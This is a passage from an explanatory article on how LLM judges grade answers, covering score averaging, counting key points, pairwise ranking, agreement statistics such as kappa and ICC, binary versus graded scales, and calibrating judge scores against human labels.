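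Averaging is less useful when the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a score, because the reasoning mostly determines the score. For example, a judge that has written that an answer leaves out an author has little doubt left about the number to give. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of the score probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without written reasoning and 0.039 with it. When judges scored RewardBench replies one at a time, removing the reasoning improved the accuracy of the mean by 6.5 points on average, and that of the most likely score by 1.4 points. Almost all of this improvement came from the three small judges. The accuracy of GPT-4o's mean rose by only 0.6 points, so the result gives little reason to remove reasoning from a strong judge.

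*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used averaging to make a judge's scores more consistent with its own comparisons. A conflict occurs when the scores for two replies disagree with the same judge's side-by-side comparison of them. With ordinary scores from 1 to 5, this happened for 23.3% of pairs with Llama-3.1-70B and 28.0% with GPT-4o. The method has the judge score on a finer scale, such as 100 points, then takes the mean and converts it back to the original scale. This reduced the conflicts to 14.9% and 22.6%. Equal scores count as a conflict if the comparison has a winner, so part of this improvement again comes from breaking ties. When the steps were tested separately, averaging helped all four judges. Adding the 100-point scale helped three of them further but made Llama-3.1-70B slightly worse.

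*TrustJudge* converts a mean score from a 100-point scale to a 5-point scale by multiplying it by the ratio of the two ranges, which turns a top score of 100 into about 4. To get 5, the evaluator has to subtract the lowest score on the 100-point scale before multiplying, then add the lowest score on the 5-point scale. Both formulas put the answers in the same order, so the choice between them matters little if the scores are used only for ranking, but it does matter if they are used as marks.

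A prompted judge's probabilities have no fixed relation to the marks a person would give. In *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) used training to create that relation. Their model evaluates proposed proof steps in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Experts marked each step from 1 to 5, with fractions allowed, for its logic, its fit with the current state of the proof and its clarity. The model writes a critique followed by whole-number scores, and the evaluator calculates means from the probabilities of the score tokens. For example, if the probability is 0.4 for a 3 and 0.6 for a 4, the written score is 4 but the mean is 3.6.

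The training penalizes errors in predicting the text of the critique and scores, as well as the squared difference between each mean and the expert's mark. A split between 3 and 4 no longer has to reflect uncertainty, because the training favours any split whose mean equals the expert's mark. The mean is therefore a prediction of that mark, and it represents partial credit to the extent that the experts awarded it.

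On 400 test records, the mean squared error for logic was 0.334, compared with 0.485 for a model trained only to write the critique and the whole-number scores. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 0.58 and 0.70 marks. A third model, with an added output layer that returns a number directly, had a slightly lower mean squared error of 0.312. But it writes no critique, and it was worse at telling correct steps from flawed ones, succeeding on 81.2% of pairs compared with 84.6% for the first model.

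These averages are simplest to compute when each possible score is a single token. A language model usually writes a decimal such as 3.8 as several tokens, and the probability of the first one, "3", covers everything from 3.0 to 3.9. Ji and colleagues therefore restrict the written scores to the whole numbers from 1 to 5. If a judge must return decimals, or if its provider does not share token probabilities, an evaluator can run the judge several times and average the scores. This approximates the same mean, but each run adds to the cost.

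### Counting parts

An evaluator can also ask yes-or-no questions about the answer and count the yeses, instead of asking for a score directly. *JFinBench* uses this method for essays and for its bookkeeping and tax forms, which have up to about 40 blanks. To mark an essay, an LLM judge first lists the key points of the reference answer, such as a conclusion, a legal requirement or the application of a rule to the facts of the case. The judge then decides whether the candidate answer covers each point, and the score is the fraction covered.

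Each judgment is still binary, and only the total is graded. This makes the score easier to check, because a student who gets 31 out of 40 can ask which nine entries were wrong, while a score of 0.78 from a single prompt has no such breakdown. Adding up many judgments also limits the effect of a single mistake by the judge. If the judge gets 5% of its decisions wrong and the errors are independent, the typical random error in the score is about 0.22 for a question with one part and 0.03 for a form with 40. The benefit is smaller if the errors are related, for instance because the judge misread a whole column.

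The result measures the share of the required content that is right, so it can serve directly as partial credit, although an examiner may decide that half the content deserves less than half the marks. But the score depends on how someone has divided the answer into parts:

- With one part for each author, "Karl Marx" gets 1 out of 2.
- If the examiner adds a part for saying that the two men wrote the book together, the same answer gets 1 out of 3.
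- If first names and surnames are separate parts, "Marx and Engels" gets 2 out of 4, even though nobody would call it half right.

A fixed list of key points at least applies the same division to every answer. For essays in *JFinBench*, the judge draws up the list itself, so two judges can differ on how many points there are as well as on which ones an answer covers. A second LLM judge re-graded all the essays, forms and short answers, and gave the same score as the first to between 71% and 84% of them, depending on which model had written the answers. Most of the differences cancelled out, so no model's overall score changed by more than 1.7 points, and the ranking stayed the same.

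Equal weighting can penalize the same mistake more than once when the parts depend on one another, as the blanks on these forms do. An early slip in a set of accounts can make several later totals wrong, and a blank-by-blank count deducts marks for each. A human examiner might deduct marks once and then check whether the rest of the working follows.

Counting required parts can also fail to penalize false additions. *JFinBench* instructs its essay judge not to deduct marks for false statements unless they contradict a key point. Under that rule, "Karl Marx, Friedrich Engels and Friedrich Nietzsche" could get full marks, and an answerer who is unsure of a name could list several. An examiner can penalize extra names by making "names nobody else" a required part.

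### Comparing with ranked answers

Some questions have too many good answers to be graded with a list of parts. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can write from the viewpoint of particular English-speaking settings between 1831 and 1930. One question asks what a religious magazine of 1903 might have said about the fate of the soul after death. The reference answers come from texts of the period, but many other answers would be plausible.

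For 520 of the 866 questions, an LLM judge simply decides whether the candidate answer is at least as good as a reference answer. The other 346 questions receive a graded score. They include every question that asks for a passage of prose or verse, or a line of dialogue. In earlier work, members of the team had found that people could tell authentic historical passages from imitations when they saw the two together, but could not necessarily rate a passage on its own. The graded scores are therefore built from comparisons, in four steps:

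1. Each question comes with at least one reference answer and several weaker answers, some written by language models and some taken from other texts. These are the anchors. The judge compares every pair of anchors twice, once in each order, and chooses the one that better fits the historical setting.
2. A Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the rating system for chess players, converts the results into a strength θ for each anchor. According to this model, the probability that answer i beats answer j is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>).
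3. The judge compares the candidate answer with every anchor, again in both orders, which gives the candidate answer a strength of its own. Subtracting the average strength of the reference answers gives the gap Δ.
4. The formula 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(a + bΔ)</sup>) converts the gap into a score between 0 and 1.

The value of b was estimated from comparisons that treated known good and bad answers as candidates. The value of a was then set to about 2.2, so that an answer as strong as the average reference answer gets 0.90.

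One question asks how a US Army engineer in 1861 would have judged whether rifled guns were about to replace large smooth-bore guns in coastal defence. The two authentic passages had strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, and the four weaker anchors had strengths of 1.34, −1.61, −2.33 and −3.12. In both orders, an answer from GPT-4o beat the two weakest anchors and lost to the next two. One likely reason for the losses is that it hinted at the eventual success of rifled guns, which an engineer of the time could not have known. The answer's strength was −1.65, about 4.5 below the average of the authentic passages, and its score was 0.159. These figures imply that b is about 0.86, which would give the weaker authentic passage a score of only about 0.72.

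Underwood and colleagues describe the score as the probability that an answer fits its context, but they adjusted the scale. The average reference answer would have scored between 0.33 and 0.65. They set it at 0.90 to make the graded scores more comparable with the pass-or-fail scores in the rest of the benchmark. A score of 0.5 therefore does not mean that half of the answer is right or that half of all readers would accept it.

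The order of the answers is also more reliable than the distances between them. For many questions, every reference answer beats every weaker anchor, so the comparisons set no upper limit on the gap between the two groups. The size of that gap depends mainly on a statistical assumption that the researchers chose in advance. Anchors of middling quality reduce this problem. If the weaker anchors were all very poor, every mediocre candidate answer would beat all of them and lose to all the reference answers, so all the mediocre answers would get the same score. The anchors therefore include some strong imitations that human editors judged partly valid.

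The method also requires more work than the others. With six anchors, the judge first makes 30 comparisons to rank the anchors, then 12 more for each candidate answer. For the question about *The Communist Manifesto*, counting names would take less work and be easier to explain.

To check the rankings, the researchers asked six readers to choose between the answers in 90 pairs, with two readers judging each pair. The two agreed on 67% of pairs, and the ranking matched a reader's choice 69% of the time. Both figures would probably have been higher if the researchers had not deliberately included many close pairs. If one system's average graded score is 0.1 higher than another's, a reader would prefer its answers on about 55% of questions.

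## Do graded scores agree with human graders?

The rankings in *Chronologic* matched a reader's choice about as often as two readers matched each other. That check is easy to interpret because each choice has only two possible outcomes. With graded scores, two graders can have nearly the same opinion of every answer and still rarely give the same number, so the same judge can look good or bad depending on how researchers measure agreement.

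### Measures of agreement

Suppose a person and an LLM judge each mark ten answers from 0 to 5.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's mark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge's mark | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose the judge and the human grader give the same mark to five of ten answers, so their raw agreement is 50%. If both report only whether an answer earned at least 3 marks, they differ only on answer 5, and raw agreement rises to 90%. The judge is no better, because its underlying marks are the same. The other four disagreements disappear because both marks fall on the same side of the threshold. Adding categories lowers raw agreement, even if the grader is no worse.

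Some matches are also luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement p<sub>e</sub> that would arise if each grader handed out the same marks in random order:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With two categories, the person accepts five of the ten answers, the judge accepts six, and they agree on nine. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.6 for joint acceptances plus 0.5 × 0.4 for joint rejections, or 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. With six possible marks, chance agreement is only 0.18, but kappa still falls to 0.39 because a 4 in place of a 5 counts as the same error as a 0 in place of a 5.

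Weighted kappa gives credit for near misses. The usual version squares the difference between the two marks:

weighted κ = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>.

D<sub>o</sub> is the average squared difference between the two marks for the same answer, and D<sub>e</sub> is the average squared difference when every mark from one grader is paired with every mark from the other. In the example, D<sub>o</sub> is 0.5 and D<sub>e</sub> is 6.9, so weighted kappa is 0.93.

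Rank correlation measures only whether two graders put the answers in the same order. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, also takes account of the marks themselves. It is the share of the total variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V<sub>answers</sub> / (V<sub>answers</sub> + V<sub>graders</sub> + V<sub>error</sub>).

Here V<sub>graders</sub> is the variance due to some graders being more severe than others, and V<sub>error</sub> is whatever variance remains.

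| Measure | Six possible marks | Two categories |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 50% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| ICC | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Raw agreement and ordinary kappa give better results for the two-category version, while the other measures give better results for the six marks. Lower kappa on a finer scale therefore does not show that the judge grades worse on that scale.

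Rank correlation has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how harshly or leniently a judge marks. If a person gives five answers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation is 1. The ICC is 0.83, weighted kappa is 0.80, and ordinary kappa is below zero. A judge can also order answers well but keep its marks too close together. In *MAGIC* (2025), a language model marked essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Its marks stayed near the average, while human graders used the full range.

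*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of earlier studies, calls a weighted kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 good and anything higher very good. These labels do not apply to correlations, which tended to be slightly higher than the weighted kappas in those studies.

### Changing the numbers on the scale

In the most direct test of the grading scale itself, Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Each grader scored every item once on each of three scales, 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students used the scales in random order. Both groups could give fractional scores on every scale.

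The researchers averaged the students' scores for each item, averaged the judges' scores, and calculated the ICC between the two averages.

| Scale | ICC between people and judges | Average difference, as a share of the scale | Implied ICC for a single person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.65 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.57 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.63 |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale. The last column estimates how consistent individual students were with one another. It is calculated from the published reliability of the 12-person average, which was between 0.94 and 0.96 on every scale. These estimates follow the same order, so the 0–10 scale seems to have made the students less consistent too, which may explain part of its lower agreement with the judges.

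The three scales differed in range but not in precision, because graders could use fractions. A grader who wanted to give 73% could write 3.65, 7.3 or 73. The result therefore does not show that coarse scales are better than fine ones, and the 0 to 100 scale did better than the 0 to 10 scale. The experiment also had no binary condition, so it cannot show whether a yes-or-no verdict would have matched people better than any of the three scales.

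The differences between scales are also small compared with other sources of variation. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC with the human average ranged from 0.596 for Mistral-7B, the smallest judge, to 0.816 for GPT-4o. Five of the six judges had their lowest agreement with humans on the 0–10 scale, but two had their highest on 0–100. Li and colleagues repeated the test for two judges at four temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 0–100 scale, the ICC ranged from 0.704 to 0.784, a larger difference than the one between the best and worst scales in the table.

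Agreement with human graders depended more on the task than on the scale. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC was 0.905 for judging how similar two sentences are and 0.862 for judging whether a text is toxic, but only 0.582 for summaries and 0.517 for open-ended chatbot replies. Agreement on chatbot replies was highest on the 0–10 scale, an exception to the overall pattern.

A low ICC does not always mean large errors. For summaries, human and judge scores differed by an average of 10.0% of the scale, compared with 10.2% for sentence similarity. An error of that size matters little when items differ greatly in quality, but it can hide most of the differences between items of similar quality. The same judge could therefore have a high ICC on exam answers of mixed quality and a low one on a set where almost everyone did well.

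Few of these tasks involve deciding whether an answer is correct. The closest is TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Its ICC was 0.565 on the 0–5 scale, 0.404 on 0–10 and 0.476 on 0–100, an order similar to the overall one. But Li and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to missing context or reference information, and most answer evaluators have that information.

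### Two labels or more

Several studies do include a binary condition. One much-used source of human labels is a competition described by Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013), in *SemEval-2013 Task 7*, in which programs labelled students' short answers to science questions. There were five labels:

- **Correct:** a complete paraphrase of the reference answer.
- **Partially correct but incomplete:** some of the required information, with nothing that contradicts the reference answer.
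- **Contradictory:** conflicts with some part of the reference answer.
- **Irrelevant:** about the subject, but without the necessary information.
- **Non-domain:** no subject content, such as "I don't know".

By these definitions, "Karl Marx" would be partially correct and "Karl Marx and Friedrich Nietzsche" contradictory. The three-way version of the task keeps "correct" and "contradictory" and merges everything else into "incorrect". The two-way version also merges "contradictory" into "incorrect", so both answers are labelled "incorrect". In the test data from SciEntsBank, the larger of the two collections, 38% of the answers labelled "incorrect" in the two-way version were partially correct in the five-way version.

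Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, tested the open-weight model Qwen 2.5-72B on SciEntsBank with all three sets of labels. Its accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. Its most common error was to confuse "partially correct" with "correct", in both directions. It also often labelled irrelevant answers as partially correct.

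Some of that fall comes simply from having more labels, and weighted kappa can't remove it. *Generative Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation for Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2024) points out that weighted kappa does not apply to these labels because they are categories. For example, a contradictory answer is not a fixed number of steps below an irrelevant one.

Random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement. Deng and colleagues ran the judge ten times on each answer and kept only the labels on which enough runs agreed. Under the strictest rule, 54% of the answers in the five-way version kept a label, and the judge's accuracy on those was still only 64%. Even when its runs agreed, the judge's label often differed from the human label.

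A fairer comparison has the judge score on the finer scale and then converts those scores to two categories. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for search results in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*. Four small open-weight models judged the relevance of passages to a query, using data from two years of a search competition. The models chose between "relevant" and "non-relevant" in one condition and used the competition's own scale in the other: 0 (non-relevant), 1 (related), 2 (highly relevant) or 3 (perfectly relevant).

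Kappa was lower on the graded scale for every model in both years. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 for binary labels and from 0.09 to 0.24 for graded ones. The models also overrated passages more often on the graded scale. Qwen-3-8B, which had the highest kappa in both conditions, overrated 21% of passages from 2019 with binary labels and 47% with graded ones.

Both comparisons inherently favour the binary condition, because four labels allow more disagreement and overrating than two. Average inflation, measured as a share of the scale's length, gives a less one-sided picture. It was larger with graded labels in five of the eight combinations of model and year, and smaller in the other three.

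The result reversed when the researchers converted the graded labels to binary ones, following the competition's convention that only a 2 or a 3 counts as relevant. After this conversion, the models overrated fewer passages than when they gave binary labels directly. This is likely because the graded scale has a label, "related", for passages that are on topic but don't answer the query. The conversion counts these passages as not relevant, while a judge with only two labels may well call them relevant. When the models overrated non-relevant passages on the graded scale, they mostly gave them one of the middle labels and rarely the top one.

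This suggests that a middle value might be useful in answer evaluation even when the final verdict is binary. A judge that can mark "Karl Marx" as partly right may be less likely to mark it as correct. But relevance differs from correctness, and these models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for stronger judges grading answers.

### Lenient judges on a strict scale

*QEDBENCH* tested much stronger judges on mathematical proofs. In the study, 48 human experts scored proofs that five AI models wrote for 272 university-level problems, on a six-value scale from 0 to 1. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven LLM judges then scored the same proofs. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass.

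The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient judge, passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of the proofs that the experts failed. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts' rate, partly because its errors cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed, so it gave the wrong verdict on about 21% of all proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate of 74.1% was further from the experts' rate, but by the same calculation, it was wrong on about 18% of proofs.

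Fairly small differences in score can cause these false acceptances. On this scale, a proof with one minor oversight gets 0.9 and passes, while a proof with one minor error gets 0.75 and fails. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores differed from the experts' by 0.13 on average, almost as much as the 0.15 gap between those two grades. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' scores.

The leniency doesn't appear to come mainly from the six-value scale. Judges might have been giving flawed proofs 0.9 instead of failing them, so the researchers also gave them a strict pass-or-fail prompt. The lenient judges stayed lenient, and Llama 4 Maverick in particular still accepted many proofs that the experts had rejected. *QEDBENCH* describes this result without giving figures, so the scale could still have had a small effect.

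The judges' written comments support this reading. Some judges identified a substantial flaw in a proof but gave it less weight than an expert would, so they passed the proof or scored it too high. A judge can make this mistake on either a binary or a graded scale.

More detailed instructions made little difference to how well GPT-5.2 Pro's scores matched the human scores. Under a second set of marking rules, which penalized proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them, the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.67. However, the experts had marked by the first set of rules, so following the second set faithfully might itself have lowered the correlation.

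The direction of the error varied with the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored answers 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, Grok 4 scored them 0.15 too low, apparently because it marked answers down for not spelling out standard steps that experts accept. Lowering every score to correct for leniency would make the scores that are already too low less accurate.

### How well people agree with one another

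A judge's agreement with a human label means little unless we know how often a second person would give the same label. For short factual answers, people agree closely. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people compared 400 such answers with reference answers and marked each one right or wrong. Overall, kappa was at least 0.93 between the two people and between each of them and an LLM judge. The lowest human agreement on any of the five question sets was 0.85. These answers leave little room for partial credit, so a graded score would add little.

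Agreement is lower when answers are explanations. *Towards Effective Tutorial Feedback for Explanation Questions* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and Brew, 2012) reports a kappa of 0.69 for BEETLE, the smaller collection used in the SemEval competition. Its original labels distinguished answers with something missing, answers with some errors, and answers with both. For SciEntsBank, graders split each reference answer into small parts and decided whether the student understood each one. They agreed on 86.2% of these decisions, with a kappa of 0.728. The labels for whole answers came from combining these decisions by rule, followed by some manual checking.

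These figures cannot show whether people agree more on two labels than on five, because nobody graded the answers separately as right or wrong. The competition's organizers produced the two-way and three-way labels by automatically merging the five-way ones.

Merging labels did not produce good agreement in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), where people rated how complete an answer was using four labels. When the researchers reduced these to "complete" and "not complete", kappa was only 0.33. The rank correlation across all four labels was also 0.33, although the two measures are not directly comparable. Some raters described the same omission in their written explanations but chose different labels because they disagreed about how serious it was, and a binary label does not resolve that disagreement.

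Raw percentages can be misleading here too. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), two to four people marked students' work on economics tasks that involved online research. All the raters agreed on 46.8% of the answers for a yes-or-no criterion about argumentation, but on only 16.5% for a criterion about coherence scored from 0 to 3. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and here also gives credit for near misses, was lower for the yes-or-no criterion (0.17) than for the graded one (0.30). This shows that a yes-or-no question can be harder to agree on than a graded one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the scale, because the criteria concern different qualities. Another yes-or-no criterion had an alpha of 0.68.

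People can agree well on partial credit when they have a detailed mark scheme. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high-school students' solutions to 14 exam problems, each marked by an expert using a step-by-step scheme. A second person marked 50 of the solutions without seeing the expert's marks. The two marks were identical for 82% of these solutions and never differed by more than one point. Four LLM judges given the same kind of scheme agreed with the expert much less closely than the second person did.

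| Grader | Same mark as the expert | Wrong by 2 marks or more |
|---|---|---|
| Second person (50 solutions) | 82.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

Even the best judge was wrong by at least two marks on more than a quarter of the solutions (last column), so the low exact agreement doesn't come only from near misses like those in the example of the ten answers. Mao and colleagues examined the 64 solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro made errors of this size. In 26 of them, the main problem was how heavily to penalize a mistake. The judge often gave credit for steps that followed from a calculation error, even where the mark scheme gave none. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual layouts.

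The judges agreed with experts more often on solutions written by language models than on those written by students. Mao and colleagues had language models solve the same problems in the style of students, and experts marked those solutions in the same way. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's mark on 67.6% of them, compared with 37.7% of the real students' solutions. When 72 student solutions that the judge had marked badly were rewritten in a standard format, it still marked 64 of them badly. A test on answers from AI systems may therefore overstate how well a judge would mark students' exams.

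Changing the instructions did not help much either. Asking the judge to verify its work first raised the share of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. Adding two marked solutions to the same problem left both Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus below 40% exact agreement. In the review of essay marking, by contrast, agreement tended to be better with detailed rubrics and sample essays.

On the computer vision exams, the best set-up agreed with human graders on partial credit more closely than the two human graders agreed with each other, so poor agreement isn't inevitable. The results may differ from those in *RealMath-Eval* because the two exam graders disagreed more, which set an easier standard than the 82% in that paper. The type of question may also matter, because grading a mathematical derivation requires working out which later steps an early mistake affects.

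### The case for binary verdicts

Many people who build evaluators for commercial products advise against graded scales. Wu's *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* describes how the grocery delivery company Instacart checks its customer service chatbot. An LLM judge reads a whole conversation and answers true-or-false questions, such as whether the chatbot's answers fit the earlier part of the conversation. In its experiments, the company found binary scoring more effective than finer scales such as 1 to 10. Wu explains that binary scoring is simpler, more consistent and closer to human judgment, and that its prompts need less work.

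Willison (2024), in *30th October 2024*, summarizes similar advice from the consultant Hamel Husain, who warns against scores from 1 to 5. Husain recommends that one subject expert judge, yes or no, whether the AI achieved the desired outcome, and write a critique explaining each verdict. Using one expert rather than several keeps the standard consistent, and the critiques record nuances that the verdict leaves out. Yan, in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, also advises developers to focus on labels such as pass or fail.

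The clearest advantage of a binary verdict is that it is easier to interpret. Two people who give a chatbot reply 6 and 7 out of 10 may not really disagree, and a developer can't tell from either number whether to fix anything. A prompt that asks for a score from 1 to 10 also has to explain ten levels, or leave the judge to invent them. This argument is strongest for general ratings of quality, which these writers mostly have in mind, and weaker for scales whose values are already defined, such as the number of authors named correctly or the marks in a step-by-step scheme.

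The claim of greater consistency is harder to assess. Wu gives no figures comparing binary and finer scales, and a company that counted exact matches would have found binary verdicts more consistent even if its judge was equally good on both. The lower kappas that Deng and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found on finer scales fit the practitioners' experience, but the same objection applies to them. Instacart also found that some yes-or-no questions stayed difficult. Its judge and human reviewers kept disagreeing about whether a reply was concise, because people disagree about that themselves.

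Binary verdicts also don't reliably make a judge stricter. The lenient judges in *QEDBENCH* remained lenient when they could only pass or fail a proof, and the models in the relevance study overrated more passages when they assigned binary labels directly than when their graded labels were converted to binary. A developer who switches to pass-or-fail marking to prevent undeserved partial credit may therefore end up with a judge that passes those answers outright.

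A single verdict also discards information, such as the partial credit that examiners gave on the physics olympiad papers. A developer can get some of this information from Husain's written critiques, but can't average them to compare two systems.

Instacart's own method avoids much of this loss by adding up the true-or-false results into a total score for each conversation, much as *JFinBench* does for essays and forms. The judge doesn't have to decide what a 7 means, and two conversations that both fall short can still get different scores. This works only if someone can break the requirements for a good answer into separate yes-or-no questions. Wu reports that language models struggle to distinguish closely related criteria, so a single fault can cause a conversation to fail several of them.

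## How is a graded score calibrated against human labels?

An LLM judge can put answers in the same order as a person and still be wrong about how many are good enough. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) give the example of a worker with paralegal experience who rates five AI-written case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means usable without edits. An LLM judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The rank correlation is perfect, but the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none.

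Calibration adjusts a judge's scores so that their values, and not only their order, match human labels. If a judge scored every answer 4 points below the human label, adding 4 to each score would be enough. Real judges' errors are less regular, so researchers estimate the adjustment from answers that both the judge and a person have scored.

### Four ways to adjust a score

Suppose a judge scores ten answers from 1 to 5, and a person marks the same answers from 1 to 9 and accepts those with 7 or more. The last three columns of the table show what each judge score becomes under three calibration methods.

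| Judge's score | Person's marks | Average mark | Constant shift | Linear fit | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 5, 7 | 6 | 5 | 4.75 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 4, 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 7, 8 | 7.5 | 7 | 7.25 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 8, 9 | 8.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The simplest method is to add a constant to every score the judge gives. If the person's average mark is 6 and the judge's is 3, the constant is 3. This works well if the gap between the two is the same at every level of quality.

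A linear fit can also stretch or shrink the scale. It uses the straight line that minimizes the average squared difference from the person's marks. Here, that line is 2.25 + 1.25 × score. The slope is above 1 because the person's marks are more spread out than the judge's scores.

Isotonic regression requires only that a higher judge score never receive a lower calibrated value, so the fit doesn't have to be a straight line. It starts from the average human mark at each judge score, which is 6 for a score of 2 and 5 for a score of 3. Because those two averages are in the wrong order, the method pools the four answers with those scores and gives both scores a calibrated value of 5.5.

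Logistic scaling, usually called Platt scaling, is for human labels that are binary. It turns a score s into a probability that the person accepts the answer:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(a + bs)</sup>).

The values of a and b are those that make the person's actual verdicts most probable, about −4.76 and 1.59 for these ten answers. Isotonic regression can also produce probabilities if each acceptance counts as 1 and each rejection as 0.

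| Judge's score | Answers the person accepts | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 of 2 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 of 2 | 0.96 | 1 |

As long as higher judge scores go with higher human marks, these methods keep answers in the order the judge ranked them, although isotonic regression can create ties. Calibration therefore can't repair a judge that ranks answers badly. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested 17 calibration methods in *Quantiles, Not Points*, and the median rank correlation with human marks was 0.494 both before and after calibration. A method can change the order only if it uses information besides the score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes one that also uses response length, because LLM judges often favour long responses regardless of quality. Including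 length made its rankings more accurate.

### The Brier score and held-out labels

The Brier score measures how closely a judge's probabilities match human labels. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the label, which is 1 if the person accepts the answer and 0 if they reject it, so lower is better. For a probability of 0.7, the squared difference is 0.09 if the person accepts the answer and 0.49 if they reject it.

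On the ten answers, the Brier score is 0.128 for Platt scaling and 0.075 for isotonic regression. Giving every answer a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25. That constant is perfectly calibrated in one sense, since the person accepts half of the answers, but it doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. The Brier score penalizes this failure as well as poor calibration, so it is more informative than a comparison of averages.

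These figures make isotonic regression look better than it is, because they come from the same answers used to fit it. It gives a probability of 1 to any answer with a score of 4, based on two answers. Suppose the judge scores five new answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the person accepts only the ones scored 3 and 5. The Brier score on these answers is 0.19 for Platt scaling and 0.33 for isotonic regression, which does worse than the constant.

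A fair test needs held-out labels, which are human labels that were not used in the fitting. When labels are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. They divide the labelled answers into, say, five groups, fit the method on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has served as the test. Related answers, such as answers to the same question, should stay in the same group. Otherwise the test may show only that the method works on new answers to questions already used in the fitting.

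The risk of overfitting depends on the number of labels and on how many distinct values the scores take. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which calibrates the combined verdicts of several judges, found Platt scaling the most robust default because it fits only two parameters. Isotonic regression overfitted when the scores were concentrated on a few values.

### How much calibration improves real scores

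Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, but their severity differed by up to 219 points. On average, Llama 3.3 gave 30 points more than the human markers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 189 fewer.

The table shows the root mean squared error on held-out essays, averaged over the judges. This measure of typical error gives extra weight to large errors.

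| Calibration | Essays with human scores | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Constant shift | 10 | 167 |
| Constant shift | 30 | 162 |
| Constant shift | 100 | 160 |
| Linear | 100 | 154 |
| Quantile matching | 100 | 178 |

Most of the improvement came from the first ten essays. The remaining disagreement was about particular essays, and no adjustment to the whole scale can remove it. One severe judge, Amazon's Nova Lite, would have wrongly failed 56% of all the essays at a pass mark of 600. Shifting its scores by a constant based on 100 essays cut this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed 16%.

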